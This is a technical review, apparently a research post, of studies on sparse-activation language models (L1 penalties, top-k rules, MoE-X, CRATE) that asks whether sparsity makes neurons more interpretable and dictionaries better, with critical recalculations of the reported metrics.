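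With the standard gate and 90% sparsity, the larger model generated text 1.53 times as fast on a CPU. On a GPU, its MLPs alone ran 2.06 times as fast. Both speedups were measured generating one token at a time, so they aren't comparable to those in the Sakana and NVIDIA paper, whose programs process thousands of tokens together.

### When should the penalty start?

The two papers seem to disagree about when to start the penalty. Cetin and colleagues got the sparsest models by applying it from the first step, and delaying it left nearly four times as many neurons active. Lomeli and colleagues found that starting it during pretraining gave no more sparsity, and often less.

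The main difference is the activation function during pretraining:

| | Cetin and colleagues | Lomeli and colleagues, standard method | Lomeli and colleagues, early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU throughout | SiLU, then R-S+ | SiLU, then R-S+ |
| Penalized quantity | gate × up | gate | gate |
| Start of penalty | first step | after the switch | first step |
| Coefficient | fixed | adaptive | fixed |
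| Sparsity | 99.5% | 89% | 88.3% |
| Increase in loss | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

(The last column is for the 0.81-billion-parameter model at the largest coefficient tested, 0.03. With the same coefficient but no penalty during pretraining, sparsity was 88.7% and the increase in loss was 0.021. The early start did more harm in the small model described earlier.)

With SiLU, an L1 penalty pushes slightly negative inputs up towards zero, which may leave many of them so close to zero that a small change can make them positive. Those neurons would then be active when R-S+ replaces SiLU, whereas without the early penalty their inputs might have stayed clearly negative. This explanation fits Lomeli and colleagues' result, but they don't test it.

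An early penalty can therefore work well with ReLU and still be useless with SiLU. It is less clear why delaying the penalty went badly for Cetin and colleagues. They kept ReLU throughout and raised the coefficient to a fixed value, and even higher values had made training unstable in earlier tests. Meta's adaptive rule raised the coefficient gradually until the model reached the target. That target was also lower, at 90% sparsity, while even the delayed penalty used by Cetin and colleagues produced 98%.

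The penalized quantity could matter too. Neither paper trains otherwise identical models while changing the activation function, the penalized quantity and the schedule one at a time, which would be needed to separate their effects.

### Why faster models can keep polysemantic neurons

Cetin et al. and Lomeli et al. measure sparsity, prediction loss, task accuracy and speed. Neither group rates neurons for interpretability or trains an SAE or transcoder on the models. Cetin et al. come closest to studying interpretability. They examine which tokens activate many neurons and describe sparsity as an interpretable lens on the model's behaviour, but they don't examine what any of the neurons represents.

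A polysemantic neuron can save as much computation as a monosemantic one. Suppose one neuron is active only on French text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and another is active on five unrelated subjects, each making up 0.2%. Both are zero on 99% of tokens, so a computer can skip them equally often. They can also be equally useful for prediction. In the earlier example of a model with one neuron, the reduction in loss depended only on how often the neuron was active, not on how many features activated it.

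The goals of faster inference and interpretability also differ on dead neurons. Skipping them doesn't change the model's output, so an engineer may accept them as long as the model performs well. But they could make the model harder to interpret. If 30% of a layer's 5,632 neurons are dead, about 3,900 are left to represent everything the layer has learned, so features are more likely to share neurons.

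Engineers can choose which neurons are active to suit the hardware. Madhyastha and colleagues wanted to speed up pretraining with a sparse format that requires neighbouring tokens to use the same neurons. They sorted the neurons into clusters, assigned tokens to clusters and placed tokens from the same cluster next to each other. They also made the weights sparse, and finished with ordinary dense training to recover the lost performance. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.866, compared with 1.863 for a dense model, and they estimate that training was 1.39 times as fast.

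That last phase makes sense if the aim is to use less compute in training, because the earlier training has already saved that compute. But it could undo any gain in the interpretability of neurons, since only the final model's neurons matter for that purpose.

Researchers could still use such models to test whether sparse training helps a dictionary. They could compare Meta's sparse model trained on 180 tokens per parameter with its SiLU model trained on 140, because the two have almost the same prediction loss. However, the sparse model's MLP has about 560 of its 5,120 neurons active on each token, so it is much less sparse than the dictionaries researchers usually train.

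## Are neurons in top-k models easier to interpret?

In small language models trained on children's stories, a top-k rule made neurons much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The evidence from larger models is weaker because researchers used more indirect measures or changed several things at once.

### A controlled comparison on children's stories

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. The models differ in $M$, the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256, which ranges from 1 to 64, and in $k$, which is 8, 16, 32 or 64. The dense models have no $k$. All 35 models trained on about 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

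The main model has $M=32$ and $k=8$, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active on a token. The researchers chose it because it was the sparsest model with few dead neurons.

To measure interpretability, they calculated AutoInterp scores for 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, using GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | |
| Dense, $M=1$ | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
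| Dense, $M=4$ (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$ (same width as the sparse model) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, $M=32$, $k=8$ | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons score 0.366 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the loss-matched model's score 0.105 above it, so the sparse model's margin over chance is about 3.5 times as large. Korznikov and colleagues describe the gain as 43%, which understates it because the raw scores include the 0.5 expected from guessing.

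The number of neurons alone doesn't explain the sparse model's higher score. The width-matched model also has 8,192 neurons per layer, but they score 0.199 lower. It also predicts text better, though, so the sparse model's neurons might be easier to describe because that model has learned less. The loss-matched model makes this unlikely, since it predicts text no better than the sparse model and its neurons score lower still.

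Width accounts for 0.062 of the 0.261 gap between the sparse and loss-matched models, and the top-k rule accounts for the rest. The contribution of width could be due to chance, because the intervals for the two dense models overlap.

### Do narrow neurons score well automatically?

The average neuron in the sparse model is active on about 1 token in 1,000. One neuron is active on the word "Today" at the start of a sentence, so a judge given that description only has to look for the word. A neuron active on a fifth of all tokens would probably be harder to describe, even if it represented a single broad property. Some of the gain in AutoInterp may therefore come from narrow firing patterns, whether or not the neurons represent more meaningful concepts.

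One could test whether training with a top-k rule makes neurons easier to interpret by applying the rule to the dense model after training and scoring each neuron only on the tokens where it stays active. If the dense model's score rose to about 0.87, training with the rule would have added little. Korznikov and colleagues don't report this test.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, pruned ordinary models by keeping only the 10 most active neurons in a layer. Those neurons explained 16% of the variance in the MLP's output in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy of classifiers that detect concepts from a few neurons also fell, from 0.83 to 0.77 in Gemma and from 0.88 to 0.83 in Llama.

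Training with the top-k rule therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on AutoInterp. In an ordinary model, the 10 most active neurons leave out most of what the MLP does. In the sparse model, the eight active neurons produce the entire output, so someone who understood them could fully explain what the MLP added on that token.

A high AutoInterp score also doesn't prove that training has found meaningful units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were trained on much larger models than the story models, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the experiment suggests freezing the neurons' input weights at random values and training everything else as another control for the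 sparse transformer.

### Strong and weak activations

Korznikov and colleagues chose the active test passages with probability proportional to activation strength, so the score mostly reflects strong activations. This matters because a neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several when weakly active, as Anthropic's researchers found with SoLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in the ordinary model Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder entries when judged on their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the test passages came from the whole range of activations.

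The dense story models were scored the same way, so the sampling doesn't obviously favour the sparse model. But the scores don't show how clean the sparse model's neurons are when they are weakly active.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. In their examples, only some of the weaker activations fit the neuron's concept. A neuron in the third layer responds to the lesson at the end of a story, and at about a tenth of its maximum activation it still responds to phrases such as "learned her lesson". Another, in the fourth layer, responds to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". But at a tenth of its maximum, it responds to ordinary words, such as the "It" in a sentence calling it foolish to throw away a telephone.

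The intervals in the table reflect only the choice of 100 neurons. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The subject matter is also unusually simple. Korznikov and colleagues write that the neurons specialize in surface patterns of syntax, character states and story conventions, and that a model this small can't represent features of abstract reasoning or world knowledge. They leave training a larger version to future work.

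### How much wider does a sparse model have to be?

Across the 35 models, validation loss roughly follows a power law:

$$\text{loss}\approx1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,k^{-0.015}$$

For the main model, this gives

$$1.696\times32^{-0.038}\times8^{-0.015}\approx1.696\times0.877\times0.969\approx1.44$$

The measured loss is 1.466, so the formula is off by 0.025. That error is more than half of the 0.044 increase in loss that the formula predicts when $k$ is reduced from 64 to 8 at this width. The formula is therefore useful for seeing the general trend, but too rough for matching two models' losses closely.

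The formula also gives the extra width needed to make a model sparser without raising its loss. For the loss to stay the same, $M^{0.038}k^{0.015}$ must stay the same. If $k$ falls from 64 to 8, a factor of 8, $M$ has to grow by a factor of

$$8^{0.015/0.038}\approx2.3$$

Taking the ends of the 95% intervals for both exponents gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.0.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a moderate increase in width can offset strong sparsity, but the factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. Their dense model with the same loss as the main model has $M=4$, so going from no top-k rule to $k=8$ took eight times the width.

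The wider model also needs more computation, even though only eight of its neurons contribute to the output. It has to compute the inputs of all 8,192 neurons to find the largest eight, which takes $256\times8{,}192$, or about 2.1 million, multiplications per token. The dense model with 1,024 neurons needs about 0.5 million for its whole MLP, so matching its loss takes about four times as many multiplications in each MLP.

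### Small circuits

If each neuron has a clear role, it should be possible to explain a prediction with a few of them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by searching for circuits, which are small sets of neurons that together produce a particular prediction. They ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the predicted token, then searched for the best combinations. They used two measures:

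$$F=\frac{\text{probability with only the circuit's neurons}}{\text{probability in the full model}},\qquad C=\frac{\text{probability without the circuit's neurons}}{\text{probability in the full model}}$$

A good circuit has $F$ close to 1, because the circuit alone is enough to produce the prediction, and $C$ close to 0, because the model can't produce the prediction without it.

Their first example is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons are enough for $F$ to reach 0.95. Some respond to individual words such as "for" and "something", others respond to names or to a character being hungry, and neurons in later layers promote "eat". Removing the circuit reduces the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random neurons hardly changes it. When the researchers forced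 the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

They repeated the search on 15 other prompts for which the model predicted the next word with a probability of at least 80%. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an $F$ of 0.95. These circuits had a median size of 12 neurons and ranged from 3 to 49.

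Some of these circuits leave out a large part of the computation. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves about 90% of the word's probability, so the model must have other ways of reaching the same prediction. With 20 neurons per circuit, 11 of the 16 prompts had a $C$ of 0.2 or less.

The circuits are small partly because of the top-k rule. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, at most 40 are active on the last token of a prompt, though earlier tokens activate others. Circuit sizes for the dense models would help show how much the rule matters, but Korznikov and colleagues don't give them. Ordinary models can also have fairly small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 100 neurons are enough to control an ordinary model's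 behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, a different task from predicting words in stories.

### Entropy in larger models

*TopK Language Models* reports on larger models, with up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. These models apply the top-k rule to the residual stream, so the units to interpret are residual dimensions rather than neurons.

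The researchers measured how selective each dimension is with token entropy. If $p_d$ is the share of the dimension's total activation that falls on token $d$ of the vocabulary, its token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d$$

The entropy is zero if the dimension is active on only one token, such as "work", and high if its activation is spread over many different tokens.

In a dense model with 24 layers, token entropy averaged about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, dropped sharply around layer 6, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the top-k models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until rising sharply in the last two layers, which have no top-k rule. The wider model had lower entropy.

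A simple calculation shows that a drop of this size could occur without any gain in meaning. Suppose that the vocabulary has $V$ equally common tokens, and that a dimension is equally active on a share $q$ of them and silent on the rest. Its entropy is

$$\log(qV)=\log V+\log q$$

Assigning tokens to dimensions at random could lower the entropy as much as the paper measured. If 64 of 1,024 dimensions are active at a time, the average dimension is active on 1/16 of tokens, which lowers the entropy by $\log16$, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms. With 2,048 dimensions, the drop is $\log32$, or about 3.5. The measured gap is largest in the first layers, where it is between 2.3 and 3.5. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the calculated drops would be 4 and 5, which are larger than the measured ones.

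Sparsity doesn't entirely explain this result, though. If a dimension were active on a random sixteenth of the occurrences of every token, its activation would still be spread over the whole vocabulary, and its token entropy wouldn't fall. Lower token entropy shows that each dimension responds to particular tokens, but not that those tokens have anything in common.

A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to address this. For each dimension, the researchers collected the tokens with high average activations and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins, weighting pairs of common tokens more heavily, and calculated the entropy of the distribution. The entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 in the dense model and 3.0 to 3.7 in the top-k models.

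The entropy measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. Three unrelated words with a cosine of 0.05 between each pair would contribute no entropy, because all three similarities would fall in the same bin. Three weekday names with cosines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would get a higher, supposedly worse, value. The average similarity would more directly test whether a dimension's tokens are related.

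### Steering and tracing single dimensions

The steering experiments in *TopK Language Models* are better evidence that some dimensions represent concepts. The researchers picked dimensions with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one dimension at every position while the model continued the prompt "Once upon a time".

Increasing a dimension labelled "number" produced almost nothing but number words. Increasing one labelled "science" produced a story about scientists, and increasing one labelled "history" produced a passage about the Romans and Greeks. Increasing the "work" dimension produced repetitive text about a power plant and an engine, which fits its label less closely.

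These dimensions clearly affect what the model writes, but the examples don't show how common they are. The researchers chose the dimensions for their low entropy and give one text sample for each. They don't measure how often steering succeeds or compare it with steering a dense model.

They also traced the "work" dimension through training. Up to about step 1,000, it responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly every layer. The top-k rule was still being introduced at step 1,000, and dimensions outside the top 64 kept 75% of their value, so this dimension had begun to specialize before the layers became sparse.

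This kind of tracing is harder with SAEs, because someone who trains a new SAE at each checkpoint has to work out which entries correspond, and some may have no counterpart. A residual dimension keeps its position throughout training, but so do the dimensions and neurons in a dense model. A top-k model therefore has an advantage only if its dimensions are easier to interpret.

### The loss of ability

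The results in *TopK Language Models* contradict its conclusion that the top-k rule doesn't materially reduce performance. The table compares the largest top-k model with two dense models, one of the same width and one half as wide. All three have 24 layers.

| | Dense, width 2,048 | Top-k, width 2,048 | Dense, width 1,024 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.76 | |
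| WikiText perplexity | 11.73 | 21.98 | 15.99 | |
| ARC-Easy | 64.1% | 32.6% | 56.3% | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 25.4% | 27.8% | 21.8% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 53.2% | 52.3% | 48.9% | 50% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 38.8% | 35.1% | 31.6% | near 0% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better. At equal width, the rule raised the loss from 2.23 to 2.45, about 10%. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by more than 31 points. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell nearly to chance. Accuracy hardly changed on WinoGrande, but the dense model was already close to chance there. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is the only test on which both models scored well above chance and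 accuracy fell only slightly.

The half-width dense model has almost the same validation perplexity as the top-k model, yet it scores 24 points higher on ARC-Easy and 3.5 points lower on LAMBADA. Models with similar average loss can therefore have very different abilities, which is a problem for any interpretability comparison that matches models only on loss.

Experiments with smaller models suggest that the number of active dimensions isn't the main reason for the higher loss. With eight layers and a width of 1,024, perplexity was 14.67 without the rule, 15.81 with $k=512$ and 16.13 with $k=64$. Keeping half the dimensions active produced about four fifths of the loss increase seen at $k=64$. One possible reason is that the rule keeps only the largest values, so a dimension can no longer carry information by being strongly negative.

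(The accuracy figures from these smaller experiments look unreliable. All six accuracies for $k=128$ are identical to the dense model's, to two decimal places, and those for $k=8$ are identical to those for $k=64$. The perplexities all differ.)

### A sparse mixture of experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested the effects of width and sparsity using chess, where the position of every piece is known. They trained eight-layer language models on written records of games and checked how well individual neurons detected 768 facts about the board, such as whether a white knight is on a particular square. For each fact, they found the best neuron and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the neuron detects most true cases and gives few false alarms. Coverage is the average of these scores.

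Wider MLPs had higher coverage, reaching 0.53 with 16 neurons per residual dimension. An SAE trained on a model with four neurons per dimension reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Using ReLU or a top-k rule usually raised coverage, especially in larger models, but the sparsest settings weren't always the best. An L1 penalty was hard to tune and did little to reduce L0, so the researchers dropped it. This failure may have depended on the setup, because Cetin and colleagues later got more than 99% sparsity from an L1 penalty in much larger models.

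Wide layers take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight expert MLPs, and each token uses two of them. One can view such a layer as a single wide MLP in which most blocks of neurons are off. MoE-X also uses ReLU inside each expert to make the active blocks sparse. Its router estimates how many neurons would be active in each expert, using the mean and variance of the expert's weights, and favours the experts with the fewest active neurons.

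About 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts were active with GELU experts, compared with only about 166 with ReLU experts. Coverage was slightly higher with ReLU, rising from 0.404 to 0.428, and board reconstruction rose more, from 0.740 to 0.840. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. Sparsity therefore helped mainly by giving the model more neurons with few false alarms.

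Sparse activations didn't always help. When Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in a dense model, coverage fell from 0.356 to 0.312 and reconstruction from 0.608 to 0.581. Anthropic's SoLU also scored lower than GELU on both measures.

MoE-X also had a head start because its training started from a trained dense model's weights. A dense model with the same amount of extra training scored 0.377 on coverage and 0.674 on reconstruction. MoE-X trained from scratch scored 0.398 and 0.657, so most of its advantage disappeared. Yang and colleagues argue that training from scratch is unfair to MoE-X because each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens.

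They then trained MoE-X on web text and compared its neurons with the entries of an SAE on GPT-2 small, using AutoInterp scores for 1,000 random units from each. They drew the active passages equally from each tenth of a unit's activation range, which tests weak activations more strictly than the method used for the story models. The small MoE-X matched the SAE, and the medium one scored higher.

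The medium MoE-X has 555 million active parameters per token, against 124 million for the GPT-2 small model that the SAE was trained on, so its better score could come from its size as well as its sparsity. Using the SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-2's perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6, whereas interpreting MoE-X's own neurons doesn't change its predictions. The small MoE-X, with 180 million active parameters, had a perplexity of 19.4.

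## Does a sparsely trained model yield a better dictionary?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether an L1 penalty or a top-k rule during pretraining improves a dictionary trained afterwards. Two experiments come close. In one, SAEs trained on two different architectures produced almost equally interpretable dictionaries. The other measured how well SAEs and transcoders recover the neurons of a top-k model, but without an ordinary model for comparison.

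### What a direct test needs

An experimenter would train the same language model with and without the sparsity penalty, on the same data, and adjust model width or training length until both models had the same prediction loss. They would then train SAEs on both models with the same recipe and compare them over a range of L0 values.

The range matters because a dictionary with more active entries nearly always has a lower error. If an SAE on the sparse model has an NMSE of 0.10 with 30 active entries, and one on the ordinary model has 0.08 with 60, it is unclear from these numbers which model is easier to decompose. Plotting error against L0 for each model allows a comparison at the same L0. The curves might also cross. A model with eight active neurons per layer could have a clear advantage at an L0 of 8 and none at 100.

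"The same recipe" is ambiguous if the dictionary describes the MLP's hidden layer, because a sparse model usually needs more neurons to reach the same loss. A dictionary of 8,192 entries has one entry per neuron in a layer of 8,192 neurons and eight per neuron in a layer of 1,024. Training the dictionaries on the MLP's output or the residual stream avoids the problem, as long as both models have the same residual width. The experimenter would also need to train each language model several times, to check that sparse and ordinary models differ more than two runs of the same kind do.

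The LessWrong post *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* is closest to this design. It trains new SAEs on ten pairs of tiny models across a range of L0 values. However, it adds an SAE's loss to the model's training objective rather than a penalty on the model's own activations.

### CRATE and GPT-2

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained SAEs on a model designed for sparsity and on an ordinary one. Their model, CRATE, has no sparsity penalty in its training loss. Instead, each layer replaces the MLP with two steps of a classical sparse coding algorithm:

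$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(\eta D^{\top}z-\eta\lambda),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}\big(h_1+\eta D^{\top}(z-Dh_1)-\eta\lambda\big)$$

Here $z$ is the layer's normalized input and $D$ is a learned matrix. The first step takes the dot product of $z$ with each column of $D$. The second computes the part of $z$ that $Dh_1$ fails to reconstruct and uses it to correct the activations. Both steps subtract a small threshold, $\eta\lambda=0.01$, which sets weak activations to zero. The layer then outputs $Dh_2$.

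CRATE's activations were nevertheless denser than those in GPT-2's hidden layer. Bai and Ma explain that the two aren't equivalent because GPT-2's MLP only adds to the residual stream, which isn't sparse, whereas the output of CRATE's layer replaces the token's vector, so its activations have to carry everything the vector contains.

CRATE's neurons scored higher than GPT-2's on automated interpretability in models with 2 to 12 layers, but lower in one-layer models. The largest gain was in the three-layer models, where one of the three scores was 0.014 for GPT-2 and 0.084 for CRATE. The scores are correlations between actual and predicted activations. Chance is therefore 0, and neurons that score 0.084 are still hard to predict.

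For the models with one, two and three layers, Bai and Ma also trained SAEs with 16 entries per neuron. They report that an SAE improved interpretability less for CRATE than for GPT-2, and conclude that CRATE has better representations to begin with. This conclusion is about neurons, but whether CRATE gives a better dictionary depends on the scores of the dictionary entries, which one can calculate from the paper's results. The table gives averages over the six layers of these models.

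| | CRATE | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, OpenAI score | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| SAE entries, OpenAI score | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Neurons, Anthropic score | 0.111 | 0.104 |
| SAE entries, Anthropic score | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Increase in prediction loss with the SAE | 0.42 | 0.29 |

(The OpenAI score uses passages of 64 tokens, half of them chosen for strong activations and half at random. The Anthropic score uses passages of eight tokens from the whole range of activations. Bai and Ma's reported gains are sums over the six layers, not averages, and the Anthropic score for GPT-2's SAE entries comes from adding the reported gain to the neurons' scores. Their OpenAI gain for GPT-2 is 6.5 points, but the individual layers add up to 8.2; the table uses the layers.)

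CRATE's neurons are easier to interpret than GPT-2's, but the dictionary entries for the two models are about equally interpretable. This is the clearest evidence so far that more interpretable neurons need not lead to a better dictionary.

The last row is less certain. Bai and Ma's "reconstruction loss" is always somewhat higher than the model's own loss, so it appears to be the prediction loss with the SAE's output spliced into the model. If so, the SAEs did more damage to CRATE in five of the six layers.

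The comparison is far from a direct test. CRATE's prediction loss was 0.23 to 0.35 higher than GPT-2's, depending on depth. Its attention layers are also different, and Bai and Ma don't report L0 for the SAEs on the two models. If weaker models are easier to decompose, CRATE's higher loss should have favoured it, which makes the lack of a better dictionary more informative. But since CRATE's activations were denser than GPT-2's, we can infer little from the result about a model that has few active neurons.

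### Recovering neurons that are already known

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on their transformer, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, with at most eight active on a token. Because each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, they could check whether a dictionary contained those vectors.

They used the third of the model's five layers, which they expected to have richer features than the layers nearest the input or output. They trained an SAE to reconstruct the MLP's output and a transcoder to predict the same output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 entries and a top-k rule with $k=8$, to match the layer. They measured recovery with the MMCS, which compares each neuron's output vector with its closest dictionary vector.

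The SAE reached an NMSE of 0.038, so it reconstructed about 96% of the variance, but its MMCS was only 0.465. The transcoder reached an NMSE of 0.010 and an MMCS of 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the transcoder's input weights with the neurons' input weights and found an MMCS of 0.564.

They repeated the experiment with other values of $k$ and two other sparsity rules, using three random seeds for each. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active entries over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Matryoshka training requires nested subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own.

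| Sparsity rule | SAE NMSE | SAE MMCS | Transcoder NMSE | Transcoder MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=8$ | 0.036 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| Top-k, $k=4$ | 0.068 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| Top-k, $k=16$ | 0.025 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $k=8$ | 0.045 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, $k=8$ | 0.053 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.559 |

The transcoder was better in every setting. The MMCS hardly varied between seeds (standard deviation at most 0.0002), but all these dictionaries describe one layer of one language model.

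Lower error didn't reliably mean better recovery. Raising $k$ from 8 to 16 cut the SAE's error by almost a third but left its MMCS nearly unchanged. The Matryoshka transcoder and the SAE with $k=8$ had the same error, 0.036, but the transcoder's MMCS was higher by almost 0.1.

### What does a cosine of 0.465 mean?

Random directions would not score zero, because each neuron's vector gets to pick its best match out of 8,192. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}=0.0625$. The largest of 8,192 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so random directions would have an MMCS of

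$$3.8\times0.0625\approx0.24$$

The SAE's score is well above this estimate, which suggests that the SAE recovered something, but the estimate holds only if the vectors spread evenly over all 256 dimensions. If the neurons' output vectors lay mostly in a 64-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary's directions were random within it, the MMCS would be about 0.45, close to the SAE's score. Any dictionary trained on the outputs would learn to stay within the subspace, even if it captured nothing about individual neurons. A fairer baseline would therefore use random directions with the same covariance as the outputs. Korznikov and colleagues don't give a random baseline for the MMCS.

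Very different dictionaries could also have the same average. If the SAE found some neurons perfectly and matched the others no better than random directions, its MMCS of 0.465 would mean that it had found about 30% of them. On the same assumption, the transcoder's 0.709 would mean about 62%. At the other extreme, every entry might be a blend of several neurons. An equal mixture of $m$ perpendicular vectors has a cosine of $1/\sqrt m$ with each of them, so 0.465 would correspond to blends of four or five neurons and 0.709 to blends of two. Someone interpreting the model would much prefer the first kind of dictionary, since at least some of its entries would be right. Telling the two apart requires the distribution of the cosines.

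A dictionary can combine low error with poor recovery partly because the two measures weight neurons differently. NMSE depends mostly on neurons that are often and strongly active, while MMCS weights every neuron equally. In Korznikov and colleagues' examples from the model's last two layers, one neuron is active on 0.45% of tokens and another on 0.01%. An SAE could miss the rarer neuron with little effect on its NMSE. Weighting each cosine by the neuron's contribution to the output would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

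### Why did the transcoder do better?

Korznikov and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but unrelated to the model's mechanism, whereas a transcoder must reproduce the MLP's behaviour across all its inputs. They stress that the SAE could have succeeded, because its dictionary was large enough to hold all the true output vectors and each output was a sparse sum of them.

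Even with the right dictionary, the SAE may select the wrong entries. The MLP finds its active neurons by multiplying its input by one matrix and keeping the largest results. The transcoder receives the same input and can copy that matrix. The SAE receives only the MLP's output, which is the sum of the active neurons' contributions, and must identify those neurons with a single matrix multiplication.

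This can fail even when the dictionary is exactly right. Suppose that eight neurons with random output vectors are active on a token, seven at strength 1 and one at 0.3, and that the encoder takes the dot product of the sum with every neuron's vector. The seven strong neurons have dot products of about 1. Those of the 8,184 inactive neurons vary around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{7\times1^2+0.3^2}}{16}\approx0.17$$

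so the largest is about 0.63. The weak neuron's dot product is about 0.3, which is lower than those of roughly 290 inactive neurons. A top-k rule with $k=8$ would probably keep the seven strong neurons and a wrong eighth one.

An iterative method would do much better. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks the vector with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Once it has removed the seven strong neurons, only the weak one is left. Its dot product of 0.3 is then easy to distinguish from the others, which now have a standard deviation of about 0.02. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports its main results with a trained one-step encoder and uses OMP only as a diagnostic.

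(An SAE's encoder doesn't have to use the same vectors as its decoder, so a trained encoder could do somewhat better than in this example.)

If the encoder is the problem, the true dictionary might give the SAE a higher error than a wrong one whose entries are easier to detect. Training would then move away from the true vectors. Korznikov and colleagues' explanation instead requires that wrong dictionaries fit about as well as the true one. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing the SAE's decoder at the true output vectors, training only the encoder, and checking whether the SAE's NMSE falls to about 0.036. If the NMSE stays well above that, the encoder is the obstacle. If it falls that low, the SAE could have used the true vectors, and training found something else that fit equally well. Korznikov and colleagues don't report this experiment.

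They argue that the transcoder's advantage doesn't come from having the same form as the MLP, because it persisted when they changed $k$ or the sparsity rule. But these runs aren't evidence against the encoder explanation, because they changed only the rule for keeping entries. Every transcoder in the table still received the MLP's input and could still copy the neurons' input weights.

Other results suggest that the ranking depends on the setting. In the interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true features of an artificial dataset, so a one-step encoder can be good enough in favourable conditions. Another post, *sparse mlp distillation*, describes training a new MLP to imitate an existing one with an L1 penalty on its activations, which effectively makes it a transcoder. The new MLP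 had a higher reconstruction error than an autoencoder, and its activations were less monosemantic. Some of its neurons just imitated neurons in the original MLP.

That experiment used an MLP from an ordinary model. A transcoder with few active entries generally can't reproduce such an MLP exactly, but it can reproduce the top-k model's MLP exactly by copying the neurons. The large advantage that Korznikov and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in ordinary models.

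### Recovery is not improvement

None of these results shows that the top-k rule made the dictionary better, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't train an SAE or transcoder on an ordinary model. The sparse model's transcoder has an NMSE of 0.01 at an L0 of 8. A transcoder trained on an ordinary model might have a much higher error at the same L0, or one nearly as low.

The MMCS can't show whether a sparsely trained model yields a better dictionary than an ordinary one, because it requires a list of true vectors for both models. In an ordinary model, the neurons' output vectors can't serve as that list. The neurons are mostly polysemantic, so a dictionary that recovered their vectors would have failed at its purpose. The comparison would have to use measures that apply to both models, such as the increase in prediction loss at each L0 and the interpretability of the entries.

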